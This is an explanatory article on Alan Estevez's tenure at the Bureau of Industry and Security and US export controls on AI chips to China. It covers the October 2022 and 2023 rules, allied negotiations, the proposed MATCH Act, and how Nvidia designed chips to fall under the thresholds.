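# Alan Estevez and the US Export Controls on AI Chips

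## From the Pentagon to the Bureau of Industry and Security

Alan Estevez is an American national security official who led the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from April 2022 to January 2025. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on goods with both civil and military uses, and licenses their export. Those goods include the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and the machines that make the processors. The head of the bureau therefore has a large say in which countries can buy the computing power for advanced AI. Under Estevez, BIS issued a rule on October 7, 2022 that cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. When he took the job, he had a background in military logistics, had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, and had said very little publicly about China.

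### How the bureau decides a licence

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a particular destination or customer. The exporter applies to BIS, and officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments generally all review the application. They can approve it, refuse it, or send it back with questions. Estevez told the Senate Banking Committee in July 2022 that when the departments disagree, any of them can escalate the case to more senior officials (*Statement of Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). In fiscal year 2021 they escalated 0.14% of applications, about one in 700, to the assistant secretaries. Estevez took this as a sign that the departments can nearly always settle their differences. The low rate could also mean that they agreed too easily, which is roughly what the bureau's critics later alleged.

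### The legal tools

Congress gave the bureau its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act requires BIS to find and control new technologies that matter to national security. Under this requirement, BIS proposed a rule on certain marine toxins, natural poisons that had never been on the US control list. The act also states as policy that controls work best when allies impose them too.

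The Entity List is the bureau's list of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. In 2019 BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce adds Huawei, 68 affiliates to Entity List*. By July 2022 the list included nearly 600 Chinese parties. News reports often call it a blacklist, a word Estevez objected to because the bureau can still let a listed company buy less sensitive goods.

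How hard it is to get a licence depends on the policy attached to it. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. In 2021, officials applied this presumption to licences for Huawei, except for items that could support only 4G or older networks, which they judged case by case on their merits.

Two other tools apply outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In August 2020 BIS widened the rule for Huawei, so that a chip made for the company in Taiwan on American machines could need a US licence even if it never passed through the United States. The US persons control limits what US citizens, residents and companies may do to support specified activities abroad, regardless of where the goods come from. When BIS applied this control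 to chipmaking in 2022, Estevez had in mind people such as an American engineer calibrating a machine on an advanced Chinese chip line, and he said he was not going after "the billing clerk".

### A career in supply

Estevez started in 1981 and spent two decades in posts with the Army, the military's traffic command and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to the Department of Defense's official biography, *Alan F. Estevez*. In 2002 he took charge of policy for the military supply chain, where he made his name by tracking cargo. During the 1991 Gulf War, commanders could not locate Pentagon shipments, and more than half of some 40,000 containers went unused. Estevez had suppliers put radio tags on their shipments and helped build a worldwide network to follow them, which won him a public service award in 2005, according to Service to America Medals' *Alan Estevez*. Export enforcement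 also involves tracking goods, though the buyer may not want them found.

In August 2011 Estevez became assistant secretary of defense for logistics and materiel readiness, with a budget of over $170 billion. He had been doing the job's duties since April 2009 and was the first career official to hold the post. From October 2013 he was principal deputy under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, in effect the Pentagon's second-ranking weapons buyer. According to Deloitte's company profile, *Alan Estevez*, that job covered more than 40,000 people and $300 billion a year in contracts.

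He oversaw the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military research, and represented the department on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Both duties were directly relevant to his later work on export controls. He left government in 2017 and joined Deloitte Consulting that June as an executive for national security strategy and logistics.

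### Recruitment and confirmation

Estevez said that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called him cold on Zoom during the pandemic and told him after 45 minutes that she wanted him for the post. He answered that he had done his time and was comfortable in the private sector, and she told him they would stay on the call until he said yes. He told this story in a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2024). The transcript is dated January 14, 2024, but the year should be 2025, since Estevez says the AI diffusion rule, the January 2025 rule on worldwide sales of AI chips, came out the day before.

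Then Ash Carter, a former defense secretary and a friend and mentor for whom Estevez had worked, called to say that Estevez was taking the job. The 2025 account puts the call the next day. CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a transcript from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, puts it a week later. In both accounts, Estevez had already accepted. In the 2022 account, he added that Raimondo had been asking Carter a lot of questions about him, and that he probably would not have had the post without Carter.

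President Biden nominated Estevez on July 13, 2021. Reuters' *Biden taps ex-Pentagon official for China tech position* noted that he had no extensive public record on exports to China and that this might help him in a Senate where China hawks had been quick to attack other nominees.

At his Senate Banking Committee hearing on September 21, 2021, Estevez called Huawei a national security threat. Reuters' *Joe Biden’s nominee for key China export post* reported that he expected the company to stay on the Entity List unless "things change". He also promised to look at Honor, the phone maker that Huawei had sold. Senator Pat Toomey, the committee's senior Republican, asked in writing what would have to change. In his reply, *Questions for Mr. Alan F. Estevez*, Estevez (2021) named no conditions. He wrote that he saw no reason to remove Huawei from the list, citing concerns about its links with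 the Chinese military, stolen intellectual property, human rights abuses and allegations that it had broken sanctions. He agreed that China posed one of the country's greatest challenges, and wrote that the United States should impose controls without allies only where it could not get effective joint ones. Commerce Department staff helped draft the written answers, so they are better evidence of the administration's position than of Estevez's private views.

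Two senators with unrelated complaints delayed the vote until more than six months after the hearing. One of them, Republican Tom Cotton, used the right of any single senator to block fast-track confirmation. Alper and Freifeld (2021), in *Senator Cotton delays vote on Biden's pick for powerful China job*, reported that he wanted answers on technology exports first. Cotton and Senator Bill Hagerty asked Estevez to commit to tighter limits on chip design software and chipmaking tools for China, in questions published in Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Hagerty Demand that Estevez Confirm Chinese Communist Party Threat* (2021). They also asked him to consider extending the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule to other listed Chinese companies with ties to the military or to human rights abuses. A year later, the bureau had taken some steps toward both.

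Cotton dropped his objection in November 2021, after Estevez said he would "aggressively" police technology exports to China. Robert Menendez, a Democrat, objected for longer because of firearms exports. The Trump administration had moved oversight of many gun exports from the State Department to Commerce, which ended congressional review of those sales, and Menendez wanted Biden to keep a campaign promise to reverse the move. Freifeld (2022), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Menendez lifted his objection on March 31, 2022, after making progress on the issue. The Senate confirmed Estevez that day, in a vote the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) described as unanimous, and he took office on April 19.

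### What an acquisition official brought to the job

"I'm not an export control lawyer," Estevez told the CNAS audience in October 2022, citing this as one reason Raimondo had wanted him. In his statement to the Senate, *Opening Statement of Alan Estevez*, Estevez (2021) wrote that his task in the Pentagon had been to give US forces "technological overmatch", meaning equipment clearly better than an adversary's. He thought the bureau should serve the same goal by keeping adversaries from getting the US technology that would close the gap. By July 2022 he was calling himself the country's "Chief Technology Protection Officer".

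"We do not balance trade with national security," Estevez said at CNAS. This was an unusual thing to say at Commerce, a department for business. He added that he did not coordinate with his counterpart on the trade side of the department when he began work on a new control. He made an exception for goods that anyone could buy elsewhere, because stopping American companies from selling those would achieve nothing. In January 2025 he took a softer position, telling CSIS that a control that hurt US companies so badly that they stopped innovating would itself be a security risk. He described the job as walking a tightrope. The two statements are compatible, since commercial damage matters in both only when it weakens national security, but the second leaves companies much more room to argue their case.

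In written answers in 2021, Estevez said he had no reason to doubt that BIS had the technical expertise to identify and control new technologies. Looking back in 2025, he said that he had never made a semiconductor and that almost no one on his team had either.

### Money, people and computers

Six days before leaving office, Estevez told the same CSIS audience that the bureau's budget had been almost flat since 2010. The exceptions he named were a small rise during an Obama-era reform and money to set up an office that screens foreign technology entering the United States, such as Chinese software in cars. That office grew from four or five borrowed staff to more than 80. He did not mention the extra funds Congress approved in 2022 for the controls on Russia, though he had thanked the Senate for them at the time. His complaint is still largely accurate for the staff who handle chips. By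 his account, licensing work had at least doubled and rules that once ran to 30 pages now ran to 250, while staff numbers had not changed.

The bureau's budget was small. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported a proposal of $303 million for fiscal year 2026, up $112 million, which puts the budget for Estevez's last year at $191 million. Enforcement received $54.7 million in fiscal year 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

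The number of enforcement agents is uncertain. Estevez put it at 125 in written answers in September 2021, but thirteen months later he spoke at CNAS of "the 200 agents". The force may have grown or he may have counted differently, but the first figure went through the department's staff, while the second was an offhand remark.

There is no such doubt about China, where Estevez had one export control officer, in Beijing, in October 2022. He thought critics made too much of this, since the officer could draw on the embassy, intelligence analysts in Washington and allied governments. Analysts can tell an officer where to look, but the officer still has to visit a Chinese factory to see whether a machine is there. That requires the consent of the Chinese authorities, who Estevez said had not been cooperative.

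The bureau's computers were outdated, and Estevez joked at a CSIS event that he was working with President McKinley's. If he wanted to know which licences the bureau had granted for a company on the Entity List, someone had to search by hand. He asked for a new computer system, more agents, more licensing officers and software to trace supply chains.

His successors in the Trump administration evidently agreed about the shortage. In their first budget request, they sought $106 million and 226 positions to add agents at home and more than double the number of export control officers abroad. Congress raised the bureau's funding by only $44 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* put the new total at $235 million and the next request at $450 million.

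### The dispute over approvals

Critics said that BIS approved 90% or more of licence applications for China. Estevez told CNAS in October 2022 that he had heard 95% and 97%, but that the reality was "closer to 67%". The bureau often returns applications with questions, and exporters usually don't reply. Most of the difference seems to arise because the higher figures leave these applications out of the total.

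If exporters file 100 applications and officials approve 67, refuse 3 and return 30, the approval rate is 67% of all applications but 96% of the 70 that got a decision. (The split between refused and returned is invented for illustration.) Estevez's figure is the better guide to an exporter's chances. He also pointed out that companies do not bother to apply when they know they will be refused, which must push up any approval rate, though nobody can say by how much.

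None of this answers the complaint about Huawei, which concerned the value and sensitivity of the exports the bureau approved. A count of applications is no defence, because it treats a licence for one instrument the same as a licence for a billion dollars' worth of phone chips. In March 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) wrote to Estevez that the bureau appeared to deny Huawei few licences if any, even for items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive goods. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, had obtained licensing data, and its *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy* referred to approvals worth tens of billions of dollars. Estevez had told the committee a week before the letter that the policy was "under assessment".

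Jeffrey Kessler, who succeeded Estevez, has gone further. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House that before the second Trump administration penalties were "anemic" and licences were being "rubber-stamped", even for companies on the Entity List. Estevez could cite a $300 million settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate in response to the criticism of penalties. The criticism of licensing has some merit, but the contrast between administrations is less clear than Kessler suggests. As of September 2021, by Estevez's account, the Biden administration had not changed the Huawei export policy it inherited from the first Trump administration.

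## The October 7, 2022 rule and who shaped it

The argument about Huawei was over licences that officials granted one at a time. On October 7, 2022, less than six months after Estevez took office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that removed much of that discretion for the most advanced technology. It presumed denial of licences for whole classes of chips and machines going to China, but set a softer standard for chipmaking goods sent to plants there owned by American or allied companies. The rule fills 30 pages of the Federal Register, and Estevez thought it might be the most complex the bureau had ever written. Citing urgency, BIS brought all of it into force within two weeks and took public comments afterwards.

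### What each part blocks

The rule's best-known part covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if the chip reaches the rule's thresholds for both computing power and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS expected the rule to add 1,700 licence applications a year, 1,600 of them from this part.

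A buyer could get round a limit on single chips by connecting many weaker ones, so the rule also requires a licence for weaker chips when the exporter knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 million billion high-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet.

Neither control would achieve much if it covered only exports from the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips in question. The first Trump administration had learned this with Huawei in 2019, when suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. The 2022 rule applies the foreign direct product rule to any chip above the thresholds that is bound for China, wherever it comes from.

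Suppose a Chinese company designs such a chip and wants TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, to make it. The Chinese company has used American design software, so it needs a US licence to send the production data out of China. If the data arrives without one, TSMC is not allowed to do anything with it. TSMC also needs a licence to ship the finished chip to China, because its factory runs on American technology. The control on the data applies even if the customer promises to sell the chips elsewhere. BIS said this was because Chinese-designed chips had ended up supporting the Chinese military before.

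All this depends on TSMC knowing who its customer is and where the chips are going. In October 2024 it emerged that TSMC might have made chips for Huawei without realising it, and BIS responded with another rule on the scrutiny of chip factories.

With foreign factories closed to it, a Chinese designer would turn to Chinese ones, so the rule restricts what they can buy. It lists eleven kinds of deposition machine, which lay down the very thin layers of metal that connect a chip's transistors, and requires a licence to send them to any buyer in China. It also requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will help make chips at a Chinese factory that produces any of these:

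- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the spacing between repeated features);
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Estevez usually gave the first limit as 14 nanometres and below, which is slightly too narrow. An exporter who doesn't know what a factory makes must still apply for a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or know-how.

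These limits apply to individual factories rather than to the companies that own them. A Chinese chipmaker could still import most tools for a plant that made older chips, and Estevez wanted to allow this because carmakers needed those chips for airbags. He acknowledged to CNAS that a tool from a much older line could be used "over and over" to make finer chips, though not at scale. Critics of the controls were still arguing about that gap in 2026.

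China could also build its own machines, so the rule requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that will go into chipmaking tools developed or produced in China. Estevez described this as a way to stop Chinese firms from copying the tools they could no longer buy. The rule goes further than that. Its list of tools includes general equipment for making electronic parts, so a Chinese firm that builds machines for older chips also faces a presumption of denial on its American components.

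Foreign machines with little or no American content fall outside all of these provisions, but the people who sell, install or repair them may be American. The US persons control requires a licence for that work at advanced Chinese factories. It relies on a power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction, which normally applies only when people know their work contributes to such weapons. BIS argued that nobody could know this in China because the government deliberately mixes civil and military industry. Servicing a memory-chip line is only remotely connected to building a missile, and a former Commerce official told The Wire China that the rule's designers had "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Three weeks after the rule came out, Estevez had no figure for how many Americans had stopped work because of it, and his staff were still writing guidance on whom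 it covered.

Lastly, the rule tightened the terms for 28 organisations already on the Entity List. Estevez described them as firms engaged in supercomputer development. That describes the seven national supercomputing centres and chip designers such as Phytium, but the 28 also include the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, the camera maker Dahua, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and several universities. The foreign direct product rule has no performance threshold for these organisations, so a Taiwanese factory using American technology needs a licence to supply them with even a low-performance chip.

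### Who was the architect?

The core of the policy was in place before Estevez arrived. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to a 2025 history in The Wire China that drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

The ideas came largely from two bodies outside the executive branch, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then led by Jason Matheny. The commission, which Congress had set up, recommended chip controls in 2021. Scholars at the center, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, had co-written reports urging the United States and its allies to control the flow of chips and chipmaking tools to China. By 2021 Matheny and these three scholars had joined the Biden administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at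 the commission. They had been told during the presidential transition to work on chipmaking tools, and they later extended the plan to AI chips.

Several former officials called Chhabra "a key architect" who won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Chhabra later joined the AI company Anthropic. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the group inside the White House and gave the policy its public rationale. In a speech three weeks before the rule, he said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* calls the policy the "Sullivan Doctrine". The policy settled an old argument in Washington, at least for a time. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) described that argument as a choice between damaging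 Chinese capabilities now and keeping American leverage for later.

Most of the legal tools behind the rule predated it. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Estevez credited Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and colleagues with stopping sales to China of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. He saw "a continuity of action" between the Trump and Biden administrations. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra also traced the contest to the first Trump administration's moves against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. That administration mostly targeted individual companies, though, and the 2022 rule extended the same methods to all of China.

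Career staff at BIS wrote the rule's text. *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, joked that the rule explained why the bureau's regulation writers had been so hard to reach for two weeks. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, who worked under Estevez, signed the rule. According to Estevez, Raimondo had told him to "go protect national security". She became more involved in the chip negotiations later.

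Estevez announced a review of China policy in July 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the October 7 rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), presented the rule as part of that review. In August, while Estevez ran the bureau, officials privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The restriction became public on September 1 and, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, caused weeks of confusion until the full rule explained it. Estevez then negotiated with allies and defended the rule in public.

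Estevez nearly always said "we" when describing decisions about the rule. The decision he most clearly claims as his own was to reject a separate proposal, which would have automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company majority-owned by a listed one. He said he saw the logic but wanted his staff to do the research and spare exporters the work of finding out who owned whom. That shows he had real authority over policy, but the design of the October rule belongs mainly to the White House group. This attribution still calls for some caution because The Wire China relied heavily on anonymous former officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former officials for its study of Biden's China policy, warned of "perhaps self-aggrandizements" in such accounts.

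### The questions before each control

Estevez told The Wire China that his team "always walked through" a short checklist before a major control. They asked what the control was meant to achieve and whether it was likely to succeed, "or are we kidding ourselves?" They also asked whether the bureau could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether it needed allies, and how the adversary would retaliate.

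He said the aim was to slow the development of AI for military use in China. But the chip controls also apply to civilian buyers, on the argument that they cannot be told apart from military ones. At the CNAS event, John Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether the harm to China's economy might exceed the harm to its military. Estevez said the rule hit only a small, high-end part of the industry and that national security would outweigh such concerns anyway. Dean Ball, who helped write the second Trump administration's AI plan, has called the military rationale "a nice lie" that hides a motive of economic competition.

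The rule looked likely to succeed in October 2022 because the United States controlled so much of the supply chain. Estevez said no foreign company made the eleven listed machines, and US technology was in the factories that made the best chips. He did not expect the advantage to last and warned against underestimating Chinese ingenuity.

Enforcement was a weaker point from the start. BIS issued a second rule on the same day to put pressure on the Chinese authorities. If they delayed an inspection for 60 days, the bureau could put the company on a warning list, and after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. This rule helps much more with a large machine in a known factory than with a small chip that someone buys legally in a third country and carries across a border. In 2026 Estevez said that his roughly 175 agents had not been enough to stop that.

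BIS let companies from the United States and friendly countries keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China until April 2023, provided the chips went to customers outside China. Estevez said that no company had told him the rule would ruin it and that the feedback was "actually pretty good". But The Wire China reported that the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a prominent lobbyist and flooded Congress and federal agencies with letters arguing that the restrictions stifled their ability to compete with foreign rivals. Estevez's account partly matches this, because he also said that the toolmakers wanted above all the same rules for their competitors.

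Estevez said in October 2022 that he did not want to guess about retaliation, and that he hoped China would notice how narrow the rule was. Beijing's first reaction was muted. He now argues that China's later limits on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, were a response to tariffs, because a response to the chip controls would have come immediately. He may be right about the rare earths, but Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) described an immediate response to later chip controls. After BIS tightened the controls in December 2024, China banned exports of key chipmaking minerals to the United States and opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

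### Going first

The need for allies was the hardest question, and the administration issued the rule without settling it. Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Netherlands' ASML also made advanced chipmaking tools. Talks with both governments had gone on for months, and neither was keen. Estevez had told the Senate that acting without allies was a last resort, but the administration did so while the talks were still going on.

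Officials acted partly because Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and they wanted the rule in place before Chinese companies could buy the chip. A former official also told The Wire China that China's military exercises around Taiwan in August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, had created an "enabling environment". Estevez gave CNAS a more tactical reason, saying that allies kept asking whether the United States had "skin in the game" and that going first was a "down payment". Going first was also fairly safe for a while, since foreign toolmakers would need time to develop substitutes for the eleven American machines.

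Estevez predicted a deal "in the near term" and said he had "zero confidence that we're not going to have a deal". Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington in January 2023, and by the end of that month both countries had agreed to impose controls of their own. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch controls took effect in September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, along with some deposition tools.

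The three governments disagreed over which tools and which Chinese companies to restrict, and over whether their citizens could service machines already in China. The American rules were tighter on every point. Raimondo took on more of the negotiating and, according to a person familiar with it, was "very willing to pressure them, threaten them". Both allies tightened their controls again, though by less than Washington wanted. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said Japan would accept the lost sales but not a conflict with the United States.

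Estevez disputes that American companies fared badly and says the talks got "close to parity". On servicing, he told The Wire China that stopping major repairs mattered more than stopping routine maintenance, which Chinese engineers can do themselves. When the interviewer asked whether Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to halt major repairs, he said, "We put controls on major repairs, yes." Pressed on who "we" meant, he said the people working on export controls collectively, which did not clearly confirm that the two countries had agreed. Chhabra still lists servicing and components among the next gaps to close.

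### The MATCH Act

Washington could have restricted Japanese and Dutch machines without their governments' agreement by applying the foreign direct product rule, since most of the machines contain some American technology. Estevez preferred to keep the rule in reserve. He told CNAS that the United States should be "judicious" with it, and that countries with similar controls of their own would get an exemption. BIS did exempt Japan and the Netherlands when it extended the rule in December 2024 to advanced chipmaking tools made anywhere in the world. An agreement between governments also removes the long-term danger that foreign companies will design American parts out of their products to escape US law.

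The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, entered the House on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) explained that the bill would cut off exports, servicing and technical support to every plant run by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC. Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls through the foreign direct product rule.

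Estevez is "not a big fan" of a blanket rule. He says it "takes away that negotiating capability", and that allied governments already knew Washington could use it. He also worried about damaging cooperation on other matters, and recalled asking himself how hard he could push "without breaking something else". But he added that some governments preferred that the United States invoke the rule, because they could then blame Washington for the lost sales, a point that weakens his own case.

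Supporters of the bill reply that talks stall without a deadline. CNAS (2026) described a coordination problem in which no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market, though it also warned that allies might balk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control* points to a 90-day waiver for negotiations making real progress, which the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would have to jointly certify. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reported that McGuire, one of the officials behind the 2022 controls, also backs the bill.

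The bill would cover every plant a company runs, which would also close the gap left by the 2022 rule's factory-by-factory limits. A chipmaker could no longer import a machine for an older line and move it to a newer one. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China's several hundred older lithography machines can already print millions of high-end chips, and that allies must urgently restrict further purchases and upgrades.

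Estevez and his colleagues got the first agreement within four months of the rule and without a public ultimatum, which supports his position. His record on servicing supports it less, because after more than three years of persuasion the allies' rules were still looser than the American ones. The waiver addresses part of his objection, but the bill would leave little room for a deal like the one in December 2024, when Washington exempted two allies whose controls were still weaker than its own.

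## Chips designed to fall under the limits

The October 2022 rule's chip controls applied only to chips that reached two numerical thresholds, and Nvidia soon had a chip for China that reached only one. BIS revised the criteria a year later. Nvidia then designed another chip to stay below the new limits, and could still sell it to China without a licence when Estevez left office.

### The 2022 test

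A chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of two thresholds. The first was an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions but not traffic to memory. The second was a computing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits (binary digits) of the numbers it processed. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication corrects for this. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits scores the same as one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits.

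The A100, which officials had already restricted in August 2022, does 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, according to NVIDIA's data sheet, so its score is 312 times 16, or 4,992. The 8-bit speed, 624 trillion, gives the same score. The data sheet also lists speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule doesn't count those. The A100 was therefore 4% over the first threshold, and its links to other chips, at 600 gigabytes a second, were exactly at the second. This suggests that BIS set both thresholds with the A100 in mind.

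Nvidia responded with the A800. *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a Lenovo Press product guide, lists the same 312 trillion and 624 trillion operations, so the A800 also scores 4,992. It differs in its links, which Nvidia rates at 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia reduced the link speed to below its threshold and left the computing power unchanged.

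Nvidia also reduced the bandwidth of its newer H100 and called the result the H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) puts the H800's bandwidth at 400 gigabytes a second, while CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts it at 300. Both figures are well under the limit of 600.

CSIS also suggests that manufacturers could sell chips with "configurable" link speeds and let buyers raise them later. The rule already covered such chips, at least on paper, because it applied to any chip that was "programmable to have" the higher bandwidth.

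Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links leave chips idle while they wait for data. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had overestimated how much this would slow training. In October 2023 it acknowledged that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for one of its models.

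### A floor that moved

At an event three weeks after the 2022 rule came out, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security asked Estevez whether the chip threshold would move as technology advanced or stay fixed. Estevez said it was a floor and that he expected "to be standing on that floor". Scharre's point was that the best chips become ordinary in time. Estevez was mainly refusing to loosen the limit for that reason, and he didn't rule out tightening it. He also said that people would of course try to get around the rule and that BIS would look for ways to stop them.

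A fixed, published threshold encourages redesign because chip designers know exactly how much performance they have to give up. BIS presumed it would deny licences for chips above the threshold and required none for chips below it, so a small change in a specification could decide whether a company had a market for its chip. FOX Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips redesigned* reported that about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales came from countries under the controls. Nvidia's data-centre sales totalled $14.5 billion in one quarter of 2023, so roughly $3.6 billion a quarter was at stake. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also calibrated chips for China in this way.

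A vaguer standard would have been harder to design around, but it would also have left companies unsure what was allowed and officials deciding case by case, as they had with Huawei. In his March 2024 speech, *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024*, Estevez (2024) defended "clear lines based on technological capabilities" as more durable than relying only on lists of companies and individual licence reviews. He also said that export controls "cannot be static". The two positions are consistent only if BIS moves the lines quickly when companies design chips that fall under them.

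By January 2025 Estevez was openly calling the 2022 test a mistake, telling CSIS, "So we realized we had the parameter wrong." He said he had learned what makes a good AI chip from chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Samsung, and from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also had colleagues in the Commerce Department's new office for semiconductor subsidies who had made chips.

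Estevez rejected the complaint that taking companies' advice brought BIS too close to industry, and the bureau probably could not have set a sensible limit without it. But BIS says it also consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before the 2022 rule, and that rule still left a gap. One of the companies now advising the bureau also had the strongest commercial reason to find the next one.

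### The 2023 test

The revised rule, which BIS released in October 2023, dropped interconnect bandwidth altogether. It kept the computing-power scale, renamed it total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density:

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

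MacTOPS is the maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the data sheet. For the A100, the formula gives 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992 again.

BIS also clarified the definition of bit length. The 2022 text used the longest input or output of an operation, so it could be read as treating an 8-bit multiplication with a 32-bit result as 32 bits. The new definition uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

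The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes the full area of each logic die made with non-planar transistors, even if some of its circuits are switched off.

Chips for data centres fall into two controlled groups. The stricter group needs a licence and contains any chip with:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

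The second group contains chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A company can ship chips in this second group to China without a full licence if it notifies BIS first and the government does not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and qualify for the same notification procedure above it.

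The TPP threshold fell from 4,800 to 1,600, as CSIS describes, but only for chips with a high enough density. BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. If a designer split an A100, which has a die area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, below the 2022 threshold. But each would also have a third of the area, so the density would still be about 6.0 and all three would need a licence. Four equal chips would not need one, because each would have a TPP of 1,248, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips to get the same computing power.

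The A800 and H800 now needed licences for export to China. BIS also extended the chip controls to more than 40 other countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them, though it generally presumed approval of licence applications for most of those countries.

### The H20

In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, L20 and L2 chips for China. The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores. Trade reports, rather than an Nvidia data sheet, put its speed at 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368. It uses the H100's die, which measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9.

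| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Caught in 2022? | Density | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | Yes | about 6.0 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | No | about 6.0 | Yes |
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 900 (reported) | Not yet on sale | about 2.9 | No |

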